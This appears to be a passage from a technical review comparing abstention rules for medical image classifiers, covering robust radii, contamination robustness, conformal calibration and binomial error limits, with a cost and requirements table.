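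The method works with any score, including local robustness and the robust radius. Using the same labels to test a threshold and to choose the next one is a complication. Testing a preset list of thresholds in a fixed order avoids this.

In *SIFT*, Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026) show how much abstention such a guarantee can require. They built a classifier that judges whether a language model's written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer, and gave the classifier an abstention rule with a limit on its error rate. Their guarantee is asymptotic, so it holds only as the number of cases grows. To meet the limit, the classifier had to abstain on 51% of cases, considerably more than they had planned. At the same 70% acceptance rate, they found no statistically significant difference in reliability between it and a simple group of classifiers.

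Calibrating the threshold doesn't improve the robustness ranking. If many wrong predictions rank near the top, the hospital will have to reject most cases to meet its target, or may find that no threshold meets it.

The limit also applies to the average error rate over accepted patients, so a classifier can meet it and still often be wrong on malignant lesions. Average conformal coverage has the same problem. The hospital can set a separate limit for predictions of "benign" if it has enough accepted cases with that prediction. With two limits at 95% confidence overall, each test is allowed a 2.5% chance of wrongly concluding that its limit is met, so the hospital needs 72 error-free "benign" predictions to show an error rate of at most 5%.

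### Guarantees of stability

Some methods already combine robustness with conformal calibration, but to control a different kind of error. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) defines robust conformal sets as sets that keep their coverage under any input change up to a given size. The proxy certificates of Zargarbashi and colleagues limit how often the system accepts a prediction that an attack has changed.

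*RRISE* (2026) calibrates the radius itself. A second model, the surrogate, estimates the top class's vote share under randomized smoothing without classifying thousands of noisy copies of each new image. The method then subtracts a safety margin, calculated from held-out images, from that share. Suppose the surrogate estimates a share of 93% and the margin is 4 percentage points. With noise of standard deviation 0.5, the smoothing formula gives a radius of 0.61 instead of 0.74. If the reduced share is still above one half, the surrogate's prediction matches the smoothed classifier's and stays the same within that radius, with at least the probability chosen in advance.

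A stable but wrong diagnosis can satisfy either of these last two guarantees. A hospital that uses the radius from *RRISE* as an abstention score therefore still needs labelled cases to limit its error rate. It can set one threshold on the radius to protect against attack, then count the errors among the images that pass.

### Costs and requirements

Once a hospital has calibrated a conformal rule, applying it to a new image requires only the classifier's usual output and a comparison with the threshold. Global robustness is almost as simple to compute, because it has a formula. Detavernier and De Bock give a short numerical search for local robustness that works for naive Bayes classifiers and generative forests, but it requires access to the model's separate probability distributions.

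How much computation the robust radius takes depends on how certain the hospital needs to be. *Holistic Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models* (2022) notes that estimates such as the CLEVER score are efficient to compute but provide no guarantee, while verification programs still scale poorly to large networks. An estimate may be enough for ranking predictions, and the binomial limit remains valid even if the estimate is poor, because it is calculated from the actual errors among accepted cases.

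The table compares the rules in their basic forms. The last column applies the binomial limit to either type of robustness.

| | Robust radius | Contamination robustness | Conformal single-label rule | Robustness with a calibrated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | With a certificate, the prediction stays the same within a given distance | The prediction stays the same for every model within the contamination limit | Sets miss the true label in at most a share α of cases on average | The error rate among accepted cases is below a limit, with chosen confidence |
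| Labelled data beyond the training set | None to compute the radius | None to compute the value | At least 9 cases for α = 0.1, and preferably hundreds | At least 59 accepted cases for a 5% limit, and 299 for 1%, if none is wrong |
| Computing cost per image | A few network runs for a quick estimate, about 2,000 for smoothing | One formula for the global measure, a short search for the local one | One run of the classifier and a comparison | The cost of the robustness score and a comparison |
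| Model types | Classifiers with numerical inputs; verifiers also need the network's internals | Generative models such as naive Bayes and generative forests | Any classifier that can score each label | Any classifier with a computable robustness score |
| Behaviour under distribution shift | The certificate still holds, but a large radius may no longer indicate a correct prediction | The value is still exact for the learned model, and the ranking often held up better than uncertainty scores in tests with small or noisy training sets | The coverage guarantee can fail unless the method corrects for the shift | The limit can fail until the hospital recalibrates on labelled cases from the new source |
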